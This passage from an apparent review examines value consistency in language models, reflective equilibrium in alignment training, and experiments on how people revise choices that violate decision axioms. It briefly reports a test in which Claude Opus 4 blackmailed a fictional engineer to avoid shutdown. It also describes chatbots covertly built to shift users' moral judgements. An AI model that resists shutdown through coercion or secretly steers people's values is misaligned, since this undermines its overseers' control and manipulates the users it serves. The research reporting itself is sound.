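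Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy that is highest when the model's expectations match the process that produced the right answers as closely as possible. For maths, a model trained on a vast amount of text is a reasonable choice. For one person's values, the right answers would have to come from that person's standpoint, which suggests that a better method would need a good model of that person. For values, they suggest using a model that developers have already aligned, but the result would then reflect the values those developers chose.

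An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how making a model's answers coherent can spread a minority view. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. After 2,048 rounds, the model was answering the science questions in an emotional style, even though adapting the four emotional answers to the 12 scientific ones would have required the fewest changes. It described photosynthesis in terms of the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They report that they chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and that two others gave similar but less consistent results.

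They also suggest that people came to see slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with innate human rights. But a slaveholder could have removed the same inconsistency by denying that everyone has those rights. A model trained on modern writing would probably reject slavery instead. Most of us would welcome that, but the verdict would come from the moral views in its training data, since coherence alone allows either correction.

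### Testing whether a model's values are consistent

Researchers check a model's values for consistency much as they check a person's. They reword questions, swap the order of the options, change the labels or the form of the answer, and look for cycles. A model that changes its answer when the order changes may just be picking whichever option comes first. Researchers need to rule out such effects before they treat a cycle as evidence about the model's values.

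Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared items in four sets of 50. In two sets, which had correct answers, they chose the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each set several times, with four wordings, both orders of the items and random labels.

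The researchers tested whether each model's choices could come from a single ranking plus independent random errors. If so, a model that picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 90% of the time, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition, even when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

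A model can fail the test without its choices forming a cycle. For example, a model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 80% of the time fails, even though its majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. Its choices also satisfy the triangle inequality, the looser test that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people. But some of the models' choices did form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

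Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings, each internally consistent. For each answer, it draws one at random and mostly follows it. When researchers add up the answers, they can find a cycle, as with Condorcet's voters. To test this, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single noisy ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

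They also estimated how many rankings each model effectively uses, where 1 means a single ranking. Two pairs of older and newer models show how mixed the results are:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

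The newer Gemma model is more consistent than the older one about moral dilemmas but less consistent about jokes. The newer Qwen model is more consistent than the older one about jokes and almost unchanged on dilemmas. Two of the Qwen estimates, the older model's for dilemmas and the newer model's for half-lives, are unreliable because the fitting did not converge well. The highest estimate for dilemmas, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, is also hard to interpret because the method allowed at most five rankings and became less accurate at five when the researchers tested it on artificial data. All seven models are fairly small, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

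Chawla and colleagues interpret several rankings as several systems of value when the questions are moral, and as confusion when they are factual. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The statistics are the same for both kinds of question, so the interpretations differ only because of the subject matter. But a model could be just as confused about a moral dilemma. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings are real, and that errors that depend on one another could produce similar results.

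If they are right, a repair that forces a model's answers into a single ranking could produce a ranking the model never uses. Two users who bring the same conflict to the same model could also get advice based on different values.

A model can make inconsistent choices and still lean one way on average. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. This tendency persists when researchers reword or translate the questions, although the values a model expresses also depend on the task and partly mirror the user's.

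Consistency wouldn't make a model neutral either. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4's single ranking is perfectly consistent, but it resembles the largest component and so leaves out the preference for protecting high-status people.

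### Is alignment training already a reflective equilibrium?

Models get many of their values from alignment training, in which developers use examples, human ratings and written principles to shape a model's behaviour. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this process already resembles wide reflective equilibrium, the version that includes background theories. He matches the parts roughly as follows:

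| Wide reflective equilibrium | Alignment training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgements | The unfiltered text a model first learns from |
| Considered judgements | Selected examples and human ratings |
| Principles | Written principles, training objectives and the model's learned behaviour |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, along with written principles and system prompts |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback, testing and retraining |

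The comparison is accurate in several ways. Developers start with a mass of conflicting material, filter it, and go back and forth between general rules and particular cases, rather than deriving a model's behaviour from a few axioms. They also use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, much as philosophers look for counterexamples to a principle. Brophy's example is a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. This behaviour did not fit the principles its developers had given it.

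The fit is weaker elsewhere. Written principles appear in the table as both principles and background theories, and Brophy also counts early drafts of them as considered judgements. He points out that developers may train the model to follow the written principles without revising the principles in response. The judgements are also filtered less strictly than philosophers require. Considered judgements are supposed to come from people who are calm, informed and trying to get the answer right, but the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined included three different scores for the same greeting.

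Brophy accepts that the developers do the reflecting, not the model. If the equilibrium belongs to anyone, it belongs to the company, which chooses the raters, writes the principles and decides when to stop. It doesn't belong to the raters, because each supplies only some of the judgements and none sees the whole set or decides what to revise. Brophy warns that a single set of principles can reflect a narrow group's norms, and recommends feedback from many communities and more than one set of principles.

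That might make the result a fairer public compromise, but it wouldn't make the result any particular user's equilibrium. The user's own judgements may differ from the compromise on exactly the points where they need help.

### Interviewing people about their own values

A model that followed the constructivist ideal would interview a person, draft principles from their answers, point out conflicts, and revise the draft until the person accepted it. Few studies come close. Those described here each cover part of the procedure, and none reports how often people accepted a proposed resolution to a conflict.

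The nearest is by Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their first experiment, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character gather apples on a grid divided into orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The interview, run by GPT-3.5, went like this:

1. The person judged a few varied examples and explained their reasons.
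2. The model suggested which features the person seemed to be relying on, and others they might consider.
3. The person explained why each feature did or didn't matter. If their idea of respect had changed, they could go through the examples once more.
4. The person judged another example, one that the model was very unsure about.

The model then used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new examples. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%. A version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second experiment, nine people judged Moral Machine dilemmas, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

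These gains may have come from the dialogue changing people's views rather than from the model discovering what they already thought, because everyone labelled the test examples afterwards. Seven of the 21 people in the first experiment, and one of the nine in the second, went back through the examples. Blair and colleagues report that the model's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect, and name five participants who reconsidered their ideas after seeing the alternatives. If a model persuades someone to care about a feature, its prediction that they care about it is more likely to be correct. Labels collected before the dialogue would have helped to separate the two effects.

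Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, worked on a larger scale. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. From each interview it drafted a "values card" describing what the person thought worth attending to, for example whether a response helps someone find actions that affirm their autonomy. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".

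89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people's values had ranked above their own. That is good evidence that a model can put people's values into words they recognise. But the graph settles differences between people, and a participant can think it fair without changing their mind.

The researchers' definition of a value also limits what a card can contain. They count only criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. "Pro-life" doesn't qualify, because they class it as an ideological commitment. Someone who opposes abortion might get a card about helping people to find wiser advisers. That person may well agree with the card, but the draft would leave out their opposition to abortion, which may be more central to their standpoint.

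Other studies cover smaller parts of the procedure. In *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), 14 people used a tool that turned their feedback into written principles, but the principles were for chatbots that plan holidays and meals. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a chatbot to infer people's values from their conversations. Participants could then compare its answers to a 57-item questionnaire with their own and read its reasons. The comparison can reveal a gap between what a person says they value and what their conversations suggest, but someone still has to decide which is right.

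A forum post, *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, proposes leaving that decision to the user. It describes software that would map a person's moral views and flag possible conflicts. For example, the software would point out when someone who calls themselves a utilitarian spends a lot of time helping a friend but could do more good elsewhere. They could then change their behaviour or decide that they are happy to favour their friends. The post only describes a plan and has no results.

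### How a model's own leanings can get in

Even if the person makes every decision, the model still has to select which conflict to mention and how to word it. The second job-seeker's pay principle, for example, conflicts with their preference for job A, which is near their parents. A question about whether pay is really all that matters to them, given how much they want to be near their parents, could press them to reconsider the principle. A question about whether they would advise a friend to turn down better pay for the same reason could press them to reconsider the preference instead. Both questions describe the conflict accurately.

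Drafting a principle involves a similar choice. If job A is also in the person's home town, their preference fits both "being near my parents matters more than pay" and "no salary is worth leaving my home town for". The person might accept whichever principle the model showed them. If their parents later moved away, the two principles would lead to opposite choices.

A model's average leanings could influence many such choices. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with those of a representative sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than the public to values associated with liberals, and less to those associated with conservatives. The results also varied between developers, and more capable models differed more from the public. The author calls these results preliminary.

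There is good evidence that models designed to change people's values can do so. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to models that followed either utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their consequences, or deontological ones, which emphasise duties and rules. Over two experiments with 15,985 exchanges, people's moral views and opinions on public policy moved towards those of the model they had talked to.

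Users may not be able to see the designer's aim. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives instructions for a chatbot to act as an ethics coach "with neutral position" while trying to "subtly influence" how people rated an immoral act, pushing low ratings up and high ratings down. Rahman and colleagues describe five-minute chats of this kind that changed people's judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. People found both kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing.

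Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model could shift people's priorities without being told to persuade them. They had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most participants first spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners and not to promote any values or recommend a decision. The others read a fixed set of considerations that the same models had written. Everyone completed a questionnaire about their values before this task, immediately after it, and after a further task without AI.

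People who had talked to a model gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, such as achievement, and less to their relations with others. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the end of the next task.

The experiment doesn't prove that the models passed on their own values. No participants talked to a human, and any conversation about a dilemma might make people think more about personal interests. All three models moved people in much the same direction, which fits either explanation. The participants were also advising strangers, and might be harder to persuade about their own lives.

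Even a temporary shift could have lasting effects if it happened while someone was approving a list of their principles, because the list would outlast the shift. Asking people what they thought of the model wouldn't reveal the shift, because their opinions of the model did not predict how far their values had moved.

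## When people see their own inconsistency, what do they revise?

In the methods described so far, a formula, a designer or a language model strongly influences which attitude is revised. Some psychologists and economists have tried a simpler method, in which they show people a conflict among their own choices and let them decide what to change. In several of these experiments, people can also reject the axiom that their choices violate, whereas algorithms that repair comparisons assume that axiom.

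### Savage's correction

The idea goes back to a dispute in the 1950s between the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Maurice Allais. Savage's theory of rational choice includes the sure-thing principle: if two gambles pay the same in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Allais devised choices in which many people break this principle. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 tickets:

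| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles, and the other tickets pay the same in the second pair as in the first. So anyone who chooses gamble 1 should also choose gamble 3, but many people choose 1 and 4.

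Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage broke his own principle when he first faced such choices, then convinced himself that he had made an error, so he gave up one of his choices and kept the principle. Allais would have kept the choices and given up the principle. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person may choose, not about how real people do. Allais thought it reasonable to value being certain of a fortune, which only gamble 1 offers.

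In 1974 Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. But the sample was small and no real money was at stake. Participants also saw the principle only as it applied to those gambles, so someone who kept their choices might have rejected the principle or just not understood the argument.

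### Letting an axiom choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which axioms they wanted to follow, and only then looked for conflicts. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six. Two were transitivity and independence, the axiom about mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third. The other four were:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are available.
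- **Stochastic dominance:** if one gamble gives a better chance of a high payout, whatever counts as high, people choose it.
- **Branch independence:** if two gambles share a part, changing that part does not change the choice between them.
- **Consistency:** people choose the same way when the same question comes up again.

The experimenters explained the axioms with diagrams in which coloured circles stood for gambles that could pay from $0 to $30. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves. Someone who adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A when the choice was between A and C. The experimenters paid each person for one decision picked at random, so adopting a bad rule could cost money.

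People might adopt rules to please the experimenters or to save effort. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six control axioms, each the opposite of a real one and deliberately unappealing. The control version of transitivity selects C over A for anyone who chooses A over B and B over C, which creates a cycle. Participants adopted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10%. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

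Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, based on questions that had led people to break the axioms in earlier research. People who had adopted an axiom broke it no less often than those who hadn't (30% versus 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant).

In the last stage, a screen showed each axiom the person had adopted next to the choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation of what the axiom implied they should choose. For example, someone might pick a 20% chance of $10 when the other options are a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switch to the $6 gamble when the $7 one is unavailable. The $7 gamble can make the $10 one look better because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize. The person could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it was.

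### What gave way

Participants faced 468 conflicts between an axiom they had adopted and their own choices. The table shows what they did, with percentages rounded:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left both standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
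| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices and dropped the axiom as well, or made new choices that still broke it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and what it implies for their choices. By that standard, almost half of the violations were mistaken choices. People were more than three times as likely to change a choice as to drop an axiom. When their choices broke a control axiom they had adopted, however, they dropped the axiom 35% of the time and changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time.

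The transitivity figures give only limited support to algorithms that remove cycles, because they come mostly from an unusual kind of cycle. The question-by-question results in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix show that 32 of the 41 violations came from a price list, in which participants made six separate choices between the same gamble and a sure amount ranging from $14.00 to $16.50. Someone who takes the gamble over $15.00 but takes $14.50 over the gamble has a cycle, because they surely prefer $15.00 to $14.50. Such a cycle is easy to recognise as a slip. In 22 of the 32 cases, people changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in none did they drop transitivity.

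Only nine violations were cycles among three gambles, like the job-seeker's cycle among three jobs. People changed their choices in five of these cases, dropped transitivity in two, and left the conflict unresolved in two. Nine cases are too few to show how people generally resolve such cycles, or whether they do.

### Why people leave conflicts standing

Across all six axioms, people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. This is weak evidence that they rejected the axioms, because they also left 33% of their conflicts with the control axioms unresolved, and few people can have been attached to those. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that participants were getting tired. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up for review and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice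 instead of using a rule cost $1, the figures were 33% and 65%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Participants may also not have cared much about the conflicts. In a separate task, only 46% were willing to give up $1 to have their reconsidered choices count for at least one axiom. The gambles in a question differed in average payout by only about $1.75, so leaving a conflict alone cost little.

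One participant said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people may use axioms to help with difficult decisions. If so, the axiom gave this person a preference where they had no clear view, and they were glad to have it.

### A redesign with the opposite result

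Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested whether this design had made the axioms look better than they were. They ran a new version with 237 people in Bonn and four of the axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and consistency. Their version of consistency was more demanding because it required people to treat two gambles alike if both gave the same chances of the same prizes, even if the prizes came up on different draws.

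They chose gambles that people might have a good reason to rank inconsistently, such as wanting to avoid regret. In this example, a single random draw determines which column pays out:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose Y over X, because with X they might get €5 when they could have had €14. They may choose Z over Y, because with Y they might get €3 when they could have had €9. But they may also choose X over Z, because with Z they might get €9 when they could have had €24. These choices form a cycle, and the same dislike of missing out explains all three.

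Participants could adopt each axiom at the start, and at the end they reviewed it along with all their related choices. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 cases (237 people, four axioms each) were clear violations of one kind or the other, and 70% of these were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for stochastic dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

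These percentages leave out everyone whose behaviour was harder to interpret, such as people who kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. When Herweg and colleagues classified people instead of single cases, 55% of participants fit no clear category.

### How each change could matter

Herweg and colleagues left out the control axioms because a sensible rule may look better next to an absurd one. Without these controls, people adopted the axioms 61% of the time on average, compared with about 85% in the earlier experiment. Support for transitivity was 68% instead of 83%. But the new experiment also explained the axioms more precisely and took place in another country, so the missing controls may not account for the whole difference. Leaving them out also means the experiment can't show how readily people adopt or obey a bad rule.

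Herweg and colleagues used more neutral wording than Nielsen and Rehbeck, who had called the axioms "rules" and told people that their choices were inconsistent with them. Herweg and colleagues called the axioms "choice assistants" and told people only what the assistant would have picked. People may be less willing to overrule a rule than an assistant.

In the earlier experiment, people also reviewed one violation at a time, so each could look like an isolated slip. In the new one, they saw all their relevant choices together. Someone who sees that they have broken an axiom twice may doubt the axiom instead of the choices. Herweg and colleagues did not separate the effects of the wording and the joint review.

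They did test whether the display mattered. Their main version lined up the gambles' payouts, as in the table above, so that people could see what they might regret. Another 112 people saw the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each gamble's prizes and chances without showing how they line up. The intentional share was hardly lower in this format, at 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 86% for branch independence. In the main version, 52% of people broke stochastic dominance at least once, but nobody did in the list format, because the lists made the better gamble obvious. The display therefore affected whether people broke an axiom more than whether they stood by their choices afterwards.

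Including people who had not adopted the axiom made the most difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck had asked people to review only violations of axioms they had adopted. When Herweg and colleagues limited their own data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13% for stochastic dominance, about 44% for transitivity and for consistency, and 63% for branch independence.

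The two experiments therefore partly answer different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked what people revise when they accept an axiom and then break it. In about 71% of the intentional violations in the Bonn experiment, the person had never accepted the axiom, so their choice didn't conflict with a rule they endorsed. Some of these people may not have thought hard about it. Someone who rejected an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, and a bored participant would have done the same. But in the other 29%, people had accepted the axiom and then dropped it, which takes some effort.

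The Bonn and Ohio studies asked different questions, which explains some of the remaining gap. The Bonn experiment had no price list, and all its transitivity violations were cycles among three gambles, which were chosen because regret could justify such cycles. Most of the violations in Ohio were slips about sums of money. People can reasonably correct those slips but defend the cycles.

### Support differs between axioms

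In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data separately for each axiom. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit an axiom with how often they did so to fit its control, adjusting for some participants contributing many more violations than others. The rate was significantly higher for the real axiom only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they conclude that people see violations of only these two axioms as mistakes.

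That conclusion is too strong for consistency. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with it, the highest rate of all. But so few people adopted its control that there were only seven violations of the control to compare with, which Bayle and colleagues accept makes a difference hard to detect.

The evidence about independence is better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, the same rate at which they changed them to fit its absurd opposite. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%), while people who did badly were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop it. If more reflection always led people back to the axiom, we would expect the careful reasoners to favor changing their choices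 more strongly than the others did.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had adopted the axiom and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the control axiom, its opposite. This confirms that people take the axiom more seriously than the control, but they still left most violations uncorrected or dropped the axiom. In the original laboratory data, the average was 71%. Many of the online participants may not have been paying much attention, since 51% of them adopted the control axiom.

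The differences between axioms could be due to complexity. Stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of gambles, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken these axioms, even with an explanation on the screen. In that case, someone who keeps their choices has failed to understand the axiom rather than rejected it.

Misunderstanding probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Bayle and colleagues point to two experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, published in 2024 and 2025, that updated Slovic and Tversky's test with real payments and larger samples. Humphrey and Kruse explained the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, using the gambles people had just chosen between, but violations persisted.

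Of the 147 participants in the 2024 experiment, 60 broke the principle at first. After reading Savage's argument for it, 32 of those 60 changed their choices to follow it. The other 87, who had followed the principle, read Allais's argument, and 31 of them switched to the pattern he defended. At the end, 61 people broke the principle, one more than at the beginning. The initial violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, for which nobody has a good argument, but afterwards 50 of the 61 fit Allais's pattern.

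People corrected choices they had no good reason for, but many accepted a reason for breaking the principle when they heard one. An adviser who presents only the case for consistency would therefore get more consistent answers, partly by leaving out an argument that some people find convincing.

### Changing a choice and changing one's mind

The gambles in these experiments were small and unfamiliar. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students how they would invest for retirement, a more important choice, though still hypothetical. Each plan would determine how much the student could spend every year from age 65.

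The researchers presented the same choices in several ways. In one case, 25% of students chose a particular plan when the screen showed its risks in two stages, but 43% chose it when shown the overall odds. The researchers then put a student's two answers side by side and asked, without mentioning an axiom, whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could keep both answers, change one or change both.

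Students might have taken the question itself as a hint to change something, so the researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session made inconsistent answers agree 46% of the time but changed answers that already agreed only 2% of the time, so being asked was not enough to make them change.

For cycles, students instead saw a message saying that the researchers could not work out how to rank the options. They could then rank the options themselves or tick a box to refuse. Students provided a ranking for 73% of the cycles. When they refused, the most common reason was that they did not know which option they preferred (46% of refusals). They said the options were equally good in only 15% of refusals. In many of these cases, an algorithm that returned a full ranking would have assigned the student a preference that the student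 could not identify.

Benjamin and colleagues see the revised choices as closer to what people really want, and two of their results support this. Inconsistencies fell from 22% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 8% at the end of the second, two to four weeks later. The students' final choices in the two sessions also matched each other more often than their initial choices did. But the match rate rose only from 68% to 72%, so most of the disagreement between sessions remained after students had made each set of choices more coherent.

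The cycles also came back. Students averaged 1.1 cycles, out of a possible three, at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end of it, and 0.8 at the start of the second. Removing the cycles had done little to change what produced them, just as Tversky's student would have kept the same rule for choosing between applicants after reversing one comparison.

The students' explanations are mixed too. In 46% of the cases where they made inconsistent answers agree, they said that they had made a mistake at first. In another 38%, they chose the explanation "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axiom because, they argue, thinking about the questions helped people to understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, the second explanation means that students' preferences changed, not that they discovered what they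 already wanted. Someone might endorse the result in either case, but only the first explanation clearly fits the idea that they were committed to it all along.

Students broke one axiom as often after reflection as before it, 14% of the time. This axiom requires people to plan a later investment the same way whether they consider it alone or as part of a longer plan that involves turning down a safe option first. When students kept different answers to any of the paired questions, they mostly said that the situations really were different (57% of the time) or that they didn't mind which option they got (25%).

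### The axiom as one more attitude

These experiments treat an axiom as something a person can hold firmly, loosely or not at all. If someone has adopted transitivity and would rather change one of their comparisons than abandon it, an algorithm that removes their cycle is doing something they want. But the algorithm still has to choose which comparison to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted how often people changed their choices, but they did not design their experiment to study how the new choices differed from the old ones, so we can't tell from their figures which comparison the job-seeker would give up.

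If someone has rejected transitivity, repairing a cycle in their comparisons would put the designer's axiom above their own choices. Some philosophers would say that rationality requires transitivity of this person anyway, but that claim needs an argument, which a survey can't provide. An algorithm that receives only comparisons cannot distinguish this person from someone who wants their cycle removed.

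None of the experiments asked about moral values, and the results may not carry over to them. Few participants probably had a settled view about a 20% chance of $10, so changing their choice meant giving up very little. Someone whose moral judgements form a cycle may be more committed to each of those judgements than to transitivity. But people may also care more about consistency when their choices affect others than when they are gambling for a few dollars.

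Money also makes some mistakes easy to see. Everyone agrees that $15.00 is better than $14.50, so a cycle on the price list looks like a mistake. The job-seeker has no such scale for comparing parents, pay and free evenings, so they could look at their cycle for a long time and find nothing in it they want to take back.

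## Do people accept the repaired ranking as theirs?

A job-seeker who would not retract any comparison in their cycle could still say whether they accept the ranking an algorithm made from it as their own. This would be an easy way to test a repair, because nobody has to decide beforehand which comparison should change. Few researchers have tried it, mostly with small groups and Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, which uses a 1-to-9 scale of answers.

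### Three unlabelled rankings

Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, had 18 graduate students compare five compact cars, both overall and for their looks. An algorithm then removed the intransitivities from their answers and produced new rankings. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, report that most of the students said the change did not represent their preferences better. That majority can be as few as ten people, and their answers do not show that they thought the change was for the worse. Linares concluded only that removing intransitivities may not be worth the effort.

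Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*, ran a similar test with 31 people, who compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport for a short break. The researchers drew up three rankings for each person:

- **Original:** calculated from the answers as they stood.
- **Automatic:** calculated after an algorithm had adjusted the answers to make them more consistent.
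- **Interactive:** calculated after the person had reconsidered some answers. An analyst pointed out the comparison that fitted worst with the person's overall scores and asked whether they wanted to change it. If they declined, the analyst went on to the next worst. This continued until the consistency ratio fell below 0.1 or the person had no more changes to make.

People then picked the ranking that represented them best, without knowing how the researchers had produced each one. They also did the whole exercise for the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, where there is a right answer. In a later presentation, Ishizaka and Antoniades enlarged the sample to 62. The table shows what people picked, leaving out those who had revised nothing:

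| Task | People counted | Original | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, first 31 people | 22 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Travel, all 62 | 39 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Distances, first 31 people | 18 | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| Distances, all 62 | 34 | 12 | 18 | 4 |

On travel, people's choices were split about as evenly as if they had picked at random, and some may have done so because the rankings could be hard to tell apart. In the larger sample, the train's average score was 18.7% of the total in the original version, 19.0% in the interactive one and 18.3% in the automatic one, though individuals' scores may have changed more than these averages did.

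On distances, the first group seemed to prefer the interactive ranking, by 13 to 5. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the 2014 text, which mixes two drafts, also gives the figures as 12 and 4, which would just reach it. The larger sample did not show the same preference. If its first 31 people are the ones from 2014, as the order of their tasks suggests, only 5 of the 16 people counted in the second group picked the interactive ranking.

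Antoniades and Ishizaka also found that the original ranking came closest to the true distances for 20 of the 31 people, the interactive one for nine and the automatic one for two. These counts are weaker evidence against repair than they seem, because 13 of the 31 had revised nothing, so their original and interactive rankings were identical. If the researchers credited those ties to the original, it may have come closest for as few as seven of the 18 people who revised something, compared with nine for the interactive ranking.

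The evidence against the automatic repair is stronger. In the larger sample, the repair had the largest average error for all five cities, while the other two versions were almost equally accurate. Southampton, the nearest city, should have received 47% of the total score. People's own answers gave it 42%, and the algorithm lowered that to 34%.

The answer scale may cause some of the inconsistency. Edinburgh is about 21 times as far from Portsmouth as Southampton is, but the highest possible answer is 9. An algorithm that spread the resulting inconsistency over the whole table would distort some of people's accurate answers.

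### Agreeing with a computed result

Other experiments seem to favour computed rankings. Cavallo and colleagues describe one from 1990 in which people ranked some options directly, worked through the problem with a formal decision method, and then ranked the options again. 80% changed their ranking, mostly towards the method's result. In a 2011 experiment, people who had seen the ranking from the Analytic Hierarchy Process also took it into account. But these people knew the method's result, so they may have deferred to it, which nobody could do in the blind test.

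In *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, Sato and Tan tested whether people with more inconsistent answers were less happy with the result, as they should be if inconsistency distorts the picture of what people want. They had 371 Japanese students who were looking for jobs compare salary, location, self-fulfilment and welfare benefits in pairs, and later rate how well the calculated weights matched their preferences. The researchers did not repair the answers. The average consistency ratio was 0.207 among students who strongly agreed with their weights, 0.209 among those who strongly disagreed, and slightly lower among those in between.

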